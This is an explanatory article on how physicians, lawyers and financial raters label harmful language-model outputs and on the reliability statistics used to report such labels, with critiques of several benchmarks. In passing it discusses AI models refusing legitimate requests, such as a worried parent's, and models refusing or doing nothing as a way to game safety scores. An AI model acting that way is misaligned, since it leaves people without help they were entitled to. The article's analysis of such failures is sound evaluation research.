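# Expert labelling of harmful outputs from medical, legal and financial language models: methods and reliability

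## How a professional's judgement becomes a harm label

In expert labelling, people with professional knowledge, mostly physicians, lawyers and financial professionals, read the answers of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and mark those that could harm someone who relied on them. An expert label is one person's judgement of whether a given output is harmful, or how harmful it is. The person who assigns the label is called a rater, and the written criteria they use are called a rubric. When a study reports that a safeguard, such as a filter or a second model that checks the first, cut harmful answers by half, it is comparing two counts of these individual judgements.

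General-purpose software is a poor substitute for professional judgement, because a polite answer can still give the wrong dose. In *Walking a Tightrope*, Hung, Ben Rim and colleagues (2023) used two automatic safety scores, designed to catch offensive or irresponsible text, to rate models' responses to legal and medical tasks. No score fell below 0.94 out of 1, but they saw a clear mismatch between those scores and what would count as safe in a legal or medical setting.

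### From one answer to a percentage

Suppose a woman with a urinary infection and long-standing kidney disease asks a chatbot what to take, and it recommends nitrofurantoin, a common antibiotic, at 100 mg twice a day for five days. This is ordinary treatment for many patients, but weak kidneys pass less of the drug into the urine, where it has to work, and leave more in the blood, where it can do damage. Physicians disagree about how low kidney function can be before the drug should be avoided. The answer is therefore debatable, and it goes through several steps before it is counted in a harm rate.

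Sampling determines which outputs raters see and the prevalence, meaning the share of harmful outputs in the set. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, started from 4,356 written consultations between primary care physicians and specialists at Stanford, picked ten frequently consulted specialties and kept ten cases from each. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had five models answer thousands of examination-style questions. They then filled 80% of their sample with questions on which no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, because they expected more wrong answers there. This is a sensible use of physicians' time, but the error rate in such a sample can't be taken as the rate that users encounter.

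The choice of raters decides whose standard of practice applies. Wu and colleagues gave each case to three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, and they concede that the ratings mainly reflect habits in academic medical centres. For *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) needed raters who could read Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria. They used two fluent speakers and put much of the medical knowledge into the rubric, which listed the statements that Nigerian treatment guidelines prohibit for each question. An answer that recommended chloroquine for malaria counted as harmful, whatever the rater thought of the drug.

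For the antibiotic, a rubric like the one Wu and colleagues used would produce a number from 1 to 9. Their scale combines the World Health Organization's definitions of severity with the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, an established way of asking a panel whether a treatment's expected benefit outweighs its expected harm. Scores of 7 to 9 mean that a physician should take the action, 1 to 3 that a physician should not, and 4 to 6 that the matter is uncertain. Severity rises with distance from the midpoint, so 3 and 7 are mild, 2 and 8 moderate, and 1 and 9 severe. The scale covers both harmful recommendations (errors of commission), such as advising an action that scores 2, and harmful omissions (errors of omission), such as leaving out an action that scores 8. Wu and colleagues told their raters to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore cost, so an expensive scan with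 no medical benefit may be rated uncertain.

The next step is to prepare the raters. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), the clinicians received the World Health Organization's harm classes and definitions before they labelled anything. Philipp and colleagues wrote guidelines with clinical examples and rulings on edge cases, and held no calibration round, in which raters compare their labels and discuss the differences. Calibration usually raises agreement, but agreement reached through discussion shows that people can learn the rubric. That is a weaker finding than physicians who had never met calling the same answers harmful.

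Raters should work without seeing each other's labels, since otherwise the second label is partly a copy of the first. The number of outputs that get more than one label varies a lot, mainly because of cost. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a second clinician labelled a subset of 114 items, so the reliability of the remaining labels has to be extrapolated from that subset. Philipp and colleagues had all ten physicians rate 200 questions and assigned two physicians to each of the other 3,600. Raters could abstain on questions outside their expertise.

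Suppose three physicians score the nitrofurantoin recommendation 1, 1 and 2, so two call the potential harm severe and one calls it moderate. An aggregation rule has to turn these scores into a single label. Under a majority rule, the label is severe. Wu and colleagues required unanimity for "severe" and otherwise moved the rating down one tier, so under their rule the label is moderate, and a headline figure that counts only severe harm would exclude it. Philipp and colleagues took a simple majority of the raters who had not abstained. When there was no majority, they used a form of adjudication, which means settling a disagreement by discussion or by a further rater, in this case a tenth physician.

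The last step is to calculate the harm rates and compare them. If raters find 48 harmful answers among 400 without the safeguard and 24 among 400 with it, the rates are 12% and 6%, and the relative reduction, the fall divided by the starting rate, is 50%. The rates depend on what is used as the denominator. Wu and colleagues report severe errors as a share of cases, and each case involves many possible actions, any of which could be wrong, so a rate per recommendation would be different and probably much lower. Labelling errors in the two groups can also push the 50% up or down.

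### What "harmful" can mean

The rubric step hides the largest choice of all, because studies use the one word for at least four things.

One kind of label records factual error. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, physicians marked each answer "correct" or "incorrect", or abstained. "Incorrect" covered false statements, missing information, answers too vague to judge and potentially unsafe remarks, so readers can't tell from the label which answers were dangerous. Philipp and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish clinical safety.

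Harm can also be labelled by the severity of the likely injury. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* uses five classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. "Severe" requires an outcome such as the need for life-saving treatment, a shortened life or major permanent loss of function. To apply these classes, a rater has to imagine a patient following the advice and estimate what happens next, so two raters who agree entirely about the pharmacology can still differ in their estimates.

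Lawyers and financial professionals often use "harmful" to mean a breach of a professional code, such as a disclosed confidence, a conflict of interest, or an investment recommendation made without asking about the client's circumstances. A breach counts even if the client loses nothing. In much of the work on AI safety, "harmful" means that the model complied with an improper request it should have refused. Gabriel and colleagues argue that this last meaning does not cover the usual medical case. A parent who asks how to treat a feverish child is making a proper request. The danger is a fluent, confident answer that is wrong, which a test that counts refusals cannot detect.

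Some invented answers show how far the meanings come apart.

| Answer | Factual error | Likely injury | Breach of a code | Improper request met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin for the woman with kidney disease | Yes, if the rater thinks her kidneys too weak | Yes, to a disputed degree | Arguable | No |
| The wrong year for the drug's approval | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accurate advice on hiding money from a spouse during a divorce | No | Financial, to the spouse | Yes | Yes |
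| A reasonable fund, suggested without asking about age or debts | No | Perhaps none | Yes, where advisers must check suitability | No |
| A refusal to advise a parent whose sick child cannot drink | No | Yes, by omission | Arguable | No |

The two raters in the study by Gabriel and colleagues disagreed about harm on 22 of 128 answers. Nearly all of these were garbled or evasive Hausa in reply to an emergency, like the refusal in the bottom row. One rater found no harmful content in them, while the other marked harm because a person in danger would learn nothing useful. The rubric allowed both readings. Gabriel and colleagues then wrote a rule that failure to convey the urgent action counts as harm in an emergency, but unintelligible text elsewhere does not. Adjudicating the 22 answers under this rule lowered the harm rate for the smaller models in Hausa from 38% to 25%, although the answers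 themselves had not changed.

### Measuring agreement

Because the labels depend on judgement, studies usually report how far the raters agreed. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. On a graded scale, researchers must first decide how close two ratings must be to count as the same. Wu and colleagues, following the RAND/UCLA method, count three ratings as concordant if they lie within a 3-point range, so scores of 7, 8 and 9 are concordant even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. In *IatroBench* (2026), a test of harmful omissions, two physicians gave identical grades to 69% of answers and grades no more than one step apart to 98%. The 98% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the physicians' average grades were 0.53 and 0.42, so most answers sat near the bottom of the scale, where it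 is hard for two grades to be two steps apart.

Percent agreement has a further weakness, which is that raters will agree fairly often even if neither of them reads the answers. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is meant to correct for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned "harmful" labels at random but at their own overall rate. If rater A flags a share p of the outputs and rater B a share q, then Pₑ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below that level. For graded scales, a weighted version gives partial credit when ratings are close.

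In a hypothetical example, two raters label 100 outputs. They agree that 45 are harmful and 45 are safe, and they disagree on the other 10, of which each rater calls five harmful. Agreement is 90%. Each rater has called 50 outputs harmful, so the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

In a second set of 100 outputs, from a safer model, the raters both call 2 harmful and both call 88 safe. As before, they disagree on 10, with each rater flagging 5 of them. Agreement is still 90%, but each rater has flagged only 7 outputs, so Pₑ is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87. Kappa falls to 0.03 / 0.13, about 0.23. The aggregation rule also matters far more. In the first set, counting any flag as harm gives 55 harmful outputs and requiring unanimity gives 45, while in the second the counts are 12 and 2.

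Kappa in its basic form needs two raters who have both labelled everything. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, drops that requirement. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels that different raters gave to the same output, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For yes-or-no labels, a disagreement counts as 1. For an ordered scale, its value can increase with the distance between the labels. Philipp and colleagues, for example, squared the distance between physicians' ratings of how difficult a question was. The calculation uses only the pairs that exist, so it can handle missing labels and suits studies in which each physician sees only part of the material.

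For numerical ratings the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of all the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the outputs and not from the raters:

ICC = σ²(outputs) / (σ²(outputs) + σ²(error))

Suppose the error variance is 0.5. If the outputs range from excellent to lethal, with a variance of 4.5, the ICC is 0.90. If the outputs are similar, with a variance of 0.5, the same raters making the same errors get an ICC of 0.50. Versions of the ICC also differ, among other things, in whether they count a rater's consistent harshness as error. If a paper reports only an "ICC" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether this harshness was counted.

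*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes agreement, an absolute measure of how close two ratings of the same thing are, from reliability, a relative measure that compares the error with the spread of the sample. A weighing scale that is off by half a kilogram is accurate enough for adults but useless for newborns. Percent agreement measures agreement. Kappa and the ICC measure reliability (as does alpha, by the same reasoning), so they change when the sample changes even if the raters do not.

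### The dispute over rare harms

The drop from 0.80 to 0.23 illustrates the first of two paradoxes of kappa that Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990. As Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) restate it in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, high agreement can go with a low kappa when one category dominates. The second paradox is that kappa can go up because the raters have different thresholds. For example, if two raters agree on 60% of items, kappa is 0.17 when each says yes to 60 items in 100, but 0.26 when one says yes to 60 and the other to 30.

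The best argument that kappa's dependence on prevalence is a fault in the statistic comes from Gwet (2008), *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. If two raters work independently, and each flags 95% of harmful outputs (their sensitivity) and leaves 95% of harmless ones unflagged (their specificity), they will agree on about 90% of outputs at any prevalence. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 when half the outputs are harmful and 0.25 when 2% are. On this view, a measure of rater quality should not change when the raters and their skill stay the same.

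Gwet addresses this by changing the model of chance. Cohen's formula treats every label as a possible guess, whereas Gwet assumes that raters guess only on the items they cannot judge and label the rest correctly. Chance agreement then requires at least one guess, and a guess between two categories matches the other label half the time. Nobody can observe how many labels were guesses, so Gwet approximates the proportion by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of outputs that the two raters flag. Half of this, 2π(1 − π), replaces Pₑ to give the coefficient AC1.

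A simpler correction is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa of Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993). It equals 2Pₒ − 1, where Pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, so it adds no information to percent agreement. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of chest X-ray readings, objects to it because most diseases are uncommon and ignoring prevalence discards that information.

Vach and Gerke (2023) defend Cohen's kappa in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They argue that high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all items belong in one category, so a measure of agreement beyond chance should be lower in that case. They also point out that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two independent raters would disagree, which makes it an odd benchmark for agreement. In their extreme example, both raters say yes to 90% of items and agree on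 80%, the lowest agreement those rates allow. Kappa is then −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76.

The table compares the two sets of 100 outputs under each measure. The last two rows give the specific agreement that de Vet and colleagues recommend. Agreement on harm is 2a / (2a + b + c) and agreement on safety is 2d / (2d + b + c), where a is the number of outputs both raters call harmful, d is the number both call safe, and b and c are the numbers that only the first rater and only the second rater call harmful.

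| Measure | 45 harmful, 45 safe, 10 split | 2 harmful, 88 safe, 10 split |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "harmful" | 90% | 29% |
| Agreement on "safe" | 90% | 95% |

The most important row for harm labels is the one showing 29%, which is the chance that, if one rater flags an output in the second set, the other has flagged it too. Gwet's two careful raters have the same problem. Among 1,000 outputs of which 20 are harmful, a rater with 95% sensitivity and specificity flags 19 of the harmful ones and 49 of the harmless ones, so most of the flags are wrong. Their kappa of 0.25 understates how accurate the raters are, but it fairly reflects how unreliable their harm labels are.

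In the Hausa study, agreement on harm was 82.8% but kappa was 0.22. Gabriel and colleagues attribute the gap to the familiar effect of a dominant category, which seems only partly right. Their published figures imply that one rater flagged about 26 answers and the other about 4. Prevalence-adjusted kappa would be roughly 0.66 and AC1 roughly 0.78, and a reader who saw only these more lenient measures might not learn that the raters had different ideas of harm.

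Methodologists disagree about which measure of agreement a study should report, but the full two-by-two table would satisfy nearly all of them, because readers can compute any of the proposed measures from its four counts, and it takes only one line. Cicchetti and Feinstein wanted agreement on positive and on negative labels reported separately. De Vet and colleagues advise the same, but consider the full table better still. Byrt and colleagues would keep kappa and add an index of prevalence, (a − d)/N, and an index of bias, (b − c)/N; the latter would have immediately revealed the Hausa raters' bias. Gwet would report AC1, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends it, or something like it, once either outcome exceeds 60% of the sample, as it does in most sets of harm labels. Vach and Gerke see no case for replacing kappa with AC1. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic,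 with a chart, and note that authors still often report a single index.

If a safeguard works, harmful outputs become rarer, and kappa will tend to be lower for outputs collected after the safeguard was added than for those collected before, even if the raters have not changed.

These numbers are often reported to readers as words. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977): 0 or below is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". The cut-offs are not based on theory or data. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* recounts that Landis and Koch acknowledged they were arbitrary but offered them as a guideline. Researchers also apply them inconsistently. Gabriel and colleagues call their 0.22 "poor", although it is "fair" on the scale. Vach and Gerke insist that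 nobody should apply these words to AC1, which tends to be higher than kappa. On the second set of 100 outputs, the same two raters' agreement would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

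## Test sets labelled by experts before any model is tested

Some researchers have experts label a test set, which is a fixed collection of questions or cases, before any model has answered it. They can then test any number of models against the same labels without consulting the experts again. Because the experts never see the models' answers, they can't favour a particular model. The drawback is that they have to label something that stands in for an answer, such as a request that no model should fulfil or a treatment that no model should recommend. A separate judge, often a language model, then decides whether a particular answer fulfils the request or recommends the treatment.

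*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces Trident-Bench, a collection of 2,635 requests for improper help in finance, law and medicine. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 2,275 items from the same fields for testing guardrails, which are filters that screen users' requests and models' replies. NOHARM, the test set by Wu and colleagues, consists of 100 real consultations, each with a menu of possible actions.

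| | Trident-Bench | ExpGuard's test set | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the raters labelled | Requests, and a model refusal for each | Requests, 1,188 of them with a reply | 4,249 possible actions |
| Who labelled | Three people with a degree, coursework and a quiz pass | Three language models, then three bank employees for finance only | Three physicians per action, from a panel of 29 |
| "Harmful" means | Breach of a professional code | Any of 13 kinds of harm for the models, illegality for the bank employees | Likely injury to the patient |
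| Disputed items | Removed | Majority label | Kept, at a lower severity |
| Published agreement | None for the requests | Kappa of 0.89 and 0.98 with the models' labels | 95.5% within a 3-point range |

### What the raters labelled

Hui and colleagues began with three written codes: the standards of the CFA Institute, which certifies investment analysts, the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, and the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. Language models wrote 1,000 candidate requests per field, each aimed at one rule. Raters then decided whether each request sought conduct that would breach a rule, and named any rule it would breach. For example, asking how to recommend a company to clients while hiding one's own stake in it counts as harmful, because analysts must disclose conflicts of interest. Asking how to trade on inside information undetected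 is also harmful, but asking for a definition of insider trading is not.

One question on the rubric's checklist is whether the conduct would probably have serious consequences, such as loss of a licence, fines or disciplinary action. These consequences fall on the professional, not on the client or patient. Trident-Bench therefore combines two of the meanings of "harmful": breach of a code and compliance with an improper request. It contains no honest questions that a model might answer dangerously.

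Choi and colleagues' items are also model-written requests. About half have a reply attached, and each item is labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

Wu and colleagues had physicians label recommended actions. They asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations on each case and got 17,278 suggestions, a median of 179 per case. A physician, helped by two models, merged near-duplicates, leaving 4,249 options, and physicians checked that each was plausible. Three physicians then scored every option without seeing one another's scores, giving 12,747 ratings. Scoring each option separately makes it possible to credit an answer for the right blood test and penalise it for the wrong drug. Wu and colleagues later used the labels to score physicians in a randomised study.

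If none of the eight models suggested an important action, it is probably missing from the menu, so no model can lose marks for omitting it. Wu and colleagues also treated the options as largely independent, with exceptions for cases such as two equally acceptable antibiotics, but the value of a scan depends on which other tests the physician has ordered.

### Who counted as an expert

The raters whom Hui and colleagues call domain experts had to meet lower requirements than most readers would expect from that term. According to an appendix, they needed a bachelor's degree, relevant coursework, and a score of at least 90% on a quiz of 20 multiple-choice ethics questions, but not a licence to practise law or medicine, or a CFA charter. Candidates who failed the quiz studied further material and took it again, so it served partly as training and only partly as selection. Even a candidate who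 learned nothing between attempts could pass by retaking it. With an 80% chance of answering each question correctly and independent attempts, that candidate would pass about one time in five at the first try and about one time in two within three tries.

There is a reasonable case for raters of this kind. They had the text of every rule in front of them, and deciding whether a request breaches a written rule is much of what an ethics course teaches. They were also inexpensive. Hui and colleagues put their labelling costs at over $18,000. Each surviving request and the refusal paired with it have three labels each, which makes 15,810 labels in all. If the total cost was close to $18,000, each label cost little more than a dollar, a rate few practising lawyers would accept.

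A rule's meaning depends partly on practice, and coursework gives students little of that. One published item is a request for a memo telling a legal team to be extra aggressive in cross-examination and to unsettle the witnesses in front of the jury. It is labelled harmful under the rule on impartiality and decorum in court. Trial lawyers might well disagree about that label, since pressing a witness hard is an ordinary part of the job and when it becomes misconduct depends on the judge and the case. All three raters called the item harmful, since the set includes only items with unanimous labels, but raters who learned the rules from similar courses may agree for that reason.

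In the ExpGuard study, three working bankers from the same bank checked the 964 financial items. They were also co-authors of the paper, which the Korean bank KakaoBank supported. Their knowledge of banking is not in doubt, but they had to mark a request unsafe only if it clearly sought illegal behaviour, and legality is at least as much a lawyer's question as a banker's. The published screenshot of the labelling page shows an item about undervaluing imports to reduce customs duties. The criteria on that page name no country, although what counts as illegal tax planning, for instance, differs between countries. As co-authors, the raters also had an interest in the result, because overturning many labels would have counted against their own method. This doesn't mean that they labelled in bad faith, but outside raters would not have had this conflict of interest.

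NOHARM has the strictest standard of the three. Of the 29 board-certified physicians, 23 were specialists or subspecialists. Where possible, Wu and colleagues assigned specialists from different institutions to the same case, so that the label would not depend on one hospital's habits.

Even when experts label the test set in advance, the choice of expert affects the result. Ten board-certified internists took 30 of the test's 100 cases with their usual reference works and no AI. Their safety score was 9.7 percentage points below the best model's. Wu and colleagues conclude that some models are already safer than generalist physicians limited to conventional tools. But generalists may also hold a somewhat different standard from the specialists who supplied most of the labels, for instance about when to order a test and when to wait. The score cannot separate these two explanations, and the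 gap might have been smaller if a panel of internists had written the labels.

### Removing the disputed items

Hui and colleagues kept a request in Trident-Bench only if all three raters called it harmful. They treated requests that only two raters called harmful as ambiguous and removed them. After this and an earlier screening for vague or irrelevant requests, 911 of the 1,000 candidates in finance remained, along with 887 of 1,000 in law and 837 of 1,000 in medicine. These add up to 2,635, but an appendix gives the total as 2,652. Hui and colleagues report that rejections were most common in medicine and law, where ethical edge cases made harm harder to judge.

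Suppose a unanimity filter keeps only the requests that all three raters flag as violations. Of 1,000 candidates, 800 are clear violations, which each rater flags 98% of the time, and 200 are borderline, which each rater flags half the time. If the raters judge independently, about 753 clear requests and 25 borderline ones will pass, which reduces the borderline share from 20% of the candidates to 3% of the test set. The labels look perfectly reliable because they are all unanimous, but the 25 borderline requests passed by luck. If three new raters of the same quality labelled the test set, all three would flag only about 91% of it.

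The perfect agreement on the remaining items therefore results from the filter. Kappa can't be calculated for these items because every label is "harmful", so observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

The votes on the original candidate requests would be informative, but Hui and colleagues report no kappa, alpha or percent agreement for them. They promise "inter-rater validation" and then describe only the unanimity rule. The survival rates are hard to interpret as a measure of agreement. At least 84% of the candidates in every field must have received three "harmful" votes, but the models had written every candidate to be harmful, so a rater who simply expected harm would nearly always have been right. Three raters who each flagged a random 97% of the finance requests without reading them would all have flagged about 91%, the share that survived.

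The filter also changes what the test measures. Trident-Bench can measure whether a model refuses requests that plainly break a professional code. Removing doubtful items is sensible for that purpose, because a model shouldn't lose marks on a question that divides the raters. But users ask doubtful questions too, and models that all refuse the flagrant requests may differ considerably on the doubtful ones. In the Hausa study by Gabriel and colleagues, much of the smaller models' harm rate depended on disputed answers, which a unanimity filter would have removed.

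Because a model could score perfectly by refusing everything, Hui and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 harmless prompts per field and counted refusals, which stayed below 1.2%. These prompts came from existing tests of legal holdings, arithmetic on financial reports and medical examination questions, none of which are near an ethical boundary. The unanimity filter had also removed most of the doubtful requests from the harmful set, so a model that refused every delicate but legitimate question could still do well on both parts.

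NOHARM also has a unanimity filter, but it applies to cases. Three physicians picked 149 candidate consultations, and specialists then reviewed each case together with its recommended management. The specialists could ask for changes, and 61% of cases received minor additions or edits. A single specialist's objection was enough to exclude a case, which will have kept out some patients whose treatment specialists dispute. But within the accepted cases, Wu and colleagues kept the options on which physicians disagreed.

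A majority rule keeps disputed items in the test set, but the final labels don't show that they were disputed. Choi and colleagues had three language models label an answer about profiting from delays in currency prices between markets. One model called it fraud, and the other two called it a recognised trading strategy. Under their rule the item is labelled "safe", the same label a plainly harmless answer would get.

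### Checking a label that is already on the screen

Three language models, from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, labelled ExpGuard's items. Choi and colleagues chose different developers so that the models would be less likely to misunderstand a technical term in the same way. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then picked one of 14 categories, 13 kinds of harm and "unharmful". Choi and colleagues kept an item only if at least two models picked the same category. They also dropped items whose label contradicted the purpose for which a model had written them, such as a request written as harmful that the labelling models found harmless. Like the unanimity filter, this check removes items whose harmfulness is debatable.

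The three bank employees then reviewed the financial items. Cohen's kappa between their final labels and the models' labels was 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for replies, which Choi and colleagues describe as almost perfect agreement. These figures do not measure how far the employees agreed with one another.

The employees also saw the models' label before choosing their own, because the labelling page displayed each item's topic, request and initial label of "safe" or "unsafe". Each employee chose a label in a first round, and they cross-checked one another's decisions in a second. The label chosen by at least two of the three employees then became final. Since there were only two possible labels, every item had such a majority.

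People tend to accept a suggested answer unless they have a definite reason to reject it, and even a slight tendency to do so raises kappa a lot. Suppose that the employees, without seeing the models' labels, would have disagreed with the models on 20% of items, and that half of all labels are "unsafe". Kappa would be 0.60. If they saw the models' labels and accepted them on three-quarters of those disputed items, disagreement would fall to 5% and kappa would rise to 0.90, about the published figure for requests, without any change in the employees' knowledge of finance. The study gives no way to tell how strong this tendency was, so the blind kappa could have been close to 0.89 or far below it.

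Since the two sets of labels were not independent, the kappa of 0.89 is better read as the result of an audit. If the labels split evenly between safe and unsafe, it means that the employees changed about one request label in 18. They found few errors they thought worth correcting, which probably rules out gross mislabelling of the financial requests.

The 0.98 for replies needs even more caution. Choi and colleagues built the wider dataset, from which the test items came, by having one model answer the requests and another refuse harmful ones. Many reply labels therefore depend on whether the reply helps or refuses, which a rater can usually tell without knowing about banking.

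### From finance to medicine and law

No physician or lawyer checked the 771 medical and 540 legal items. Choi and colleagues say that limited resources restricted the expert check to finance. They argue that the high agreement there supports the labelling procedure in general, and so the medical and legal labels too. This argument holds only if the three models are about as dependable in medicine and law as in finance.

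Their own counts give some reason to doubt this, because the test set came from a pool of 26,460 specialised items that the models had labelled before filtering.

| | Finance | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items labelled | 9,890 | 6,450 | 10,120 |
| All three models chose the same category | 75.6% | 68.7% | 50.5% |
| Two of the three did | 22.4% | 27.7% | 41.2% |
| No two did, so the item was dropped | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.3% |

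The bankers checked the finance labels, on which the models agreed most. Among the items that passed the vote, 45% of the medical labels came from a two-to-one vote, compared with 23% in finance. A split vote doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because the models were choosing among 14 categories. Two of them could agree that a request was unsafe but differ on whether the problem was controlled substances or unqualified advice. But agreement between the models is the only evidence on labelling quality that covers all three fields, and it suggests that finance was the easiest to label.

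The bankers' criterion doesn't carry over well to medicine either. They marked requests unsafe only for illegality, but danger in medicine seldom has much to do with the law. One published example of a harmful medical request asks how to give intravenous nutrition by another route, and it is considered harmful because an untrained person could cause an infection or injury. That request would probably count as safe under the bankers' rule. Their agreement with the models on what is illegal in finance is therefore weak evidence that the same models can recognise what would injure a patient.

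The test results are consistent with less accurate medical labels, though there are other possible explanations. Choi and colleagues report F1, a score out of 100 that combines a filter's sensitivity with the share of its flags that are correct. On replies, their own filter scores 96.7 in finance, 92.4 in law and 86.2 in medicine. WildGuard, an earlier general-purpose filter, scores 82.4, 83.1 and 62.8. Medical replies may be harder to judge. If their labels are also less accurate, some of a filter's correct judgements will be counted as errors.

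The comparison between these two filters has a further problem. The three models that labelled the test items also labelled the specialised part of the data on which Choi and colleagues trained their filter. In finance, the bankers had a chance to correct the test labels, but in medicine and law, a filter that had learned the models' mistakes would score well by repeating them. This could explain part of its lead over WildGuard in those fields. It would help to have physicians who had not seen the models' labels check a random 200 of the medical items. If about 10% of the labels turned out to be wrong, that estimate of the error rate would be accurate to within roughly four percentage points.

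### What 95.5% concordance covers

Wu and colleagues avoided the problem of visible labels by having each physician score the options alone. Their main figure for agreement is 95.5% concordance, meaning three scores within a 3-point range. It covers only options classified as appropriate or inappropriate and leaves out those classified as uncertain, which is where a divided panel would be most likely to place an option.

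Like any percent agreement, concordance includes agreement by chance. Three scores from 1 to 9 can combine in 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 ways. They are concordant if all three fall within one of the seven 3-point ranges, from 1–3 to 7–9. Each range contains 27 combinations, but each of the six pairs of neighbouring ranges shares 8, which leaves 7 × 27 − 6 × 8 = 141 concordant combinations, or 19% of the total. The physicians agreed far more often than that, so they were clearly not guessing.

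However, random scoring over the whole scale is an easy standard to beat. Physicians who agreed that an action was appropriate but chose its severity (7, 8 or 9) at random would be concordant every time. The 95.5% figure therefore supports the division into appropriate and inappropriate actions, but is almost no evidence about severity.

Wu and colleagues also report that scores were nearly identical, for example 8, 8 and 9, for 84% of options, which is a stricter and more informative measure of agreement. Physicians choosing at random within the band would be that close 56% of the time. The panel therefore shared some sense of severity, but the margin over chance is much smaller than one would assume from the headline figure. It would be smaller still if the physicians favoured particular scores, such as 8.

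### Severe harm and doing nothing

The unanimity rule for severe harm makes up for some of this uncertainty by making false alarms rare. If each of the three physicians, judging independently, wrongly calls an option severe 5% of the time, all three will do so about once in 8,000 options. The rule also misses many severe options. If each physician recognises a truly severe option 80% of the time, all three will do so only 51% of the time, and the other 49% will be labelled moderate or milder. The published count of severe errors is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Unlike the filter in Trident-Bench, this rule keeps disputed options in the test, and a model that gets one wrong still loses marks.

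In the first version of the study, which tested 31 models, omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors and about half of all harmful errors. In a 2026 revision, they make up more than 80% of severe errors. Wu and colleagues infer that the main danger is what models fail to recommend. They are probably right, but the set of options offered accounts for part of the figure. When they simulated a model that picks options at random, 63.9% of its severe errors were omissions, about 13 percentage points lower than the tested models' share in the first version.

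Another simulated model always recommends only reassurance. It made 29 severe errors in the 100 cases and caused severe harm in about 29% of cases, compared with 22.2% for the worst real model and about 9% for the best. The 2026 revision raises the do-nothing figure to 37%. Since this model orders no tests and prescribes no drugs, its harm rate depends almost entirely on the expert labels and is roughly the share of cases in which all three physicians thought that leaving out some action could do severe harm. The rate also depends on the selection of cases, which the physicians had picked partly for clinical significance, so it can't be used to estimate how often inaction harms ordinary patients.

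Wu and colleagues write that doing nothing produced more harm than any model they evaluated, which is true when harm is measured by the share of cases with severe harm. But the two weakest models made about 40 severe errors each, compared with 29 for doing nothing. The two measures differ because a model can make several severe errors in the same case.

A model that declined every request would get the best possible score on Trident-Bench, but on NOHARM it would do about as badly as the do-nothing model, because it would omit every test and treatment the physicians considered essential.

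## Physicians rating model answers and how far they agree

A free-text answer can go wrong in ways that nobody listed in advance, so many researchers have physicians read and rate a model's actual answers. Physicians used this method long before language models, when they read hospital records to judge whether treatment had injured a patient and whether better care would have prevented the injury. They ran into several of the problems that researchers now face when physicians rate chatbots.

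### Preventable harm in hospital records

In *The reliability of medical record review for estimating adverse event rates* (2002), Thomas and colleagues tested how repeatable such judgements are by comparing three independent reviews of 500 records of hospital stays in Utah and Colorado. Kappa between the sets of reviews was 0.40 to 0.41 for adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care. It was 0.19 to 0.23 for negligent adverse events, where reviewers also had to decide that the care was substandard. Part of this drop may be due to the rarity of negligent events, since kappa tends to fall when one label dominates. The estimated event rates also varied substantially with how many reviewers had to agree and how confident they had to be.

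The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, relied on judgements of this kind for its famous estimate that medical errors might kill as many as 98,000 hospital patients a year. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* re-examined the two studies that the Institute had cited. They supported its statement that 2.9% to 3.7% of admissions involve an adverse event, but gave much weaker support for the number of preventable deaths. The original studies had not defined a preventable adverse event, and nobody had formally assessed the reliability of the judgements about preventability.

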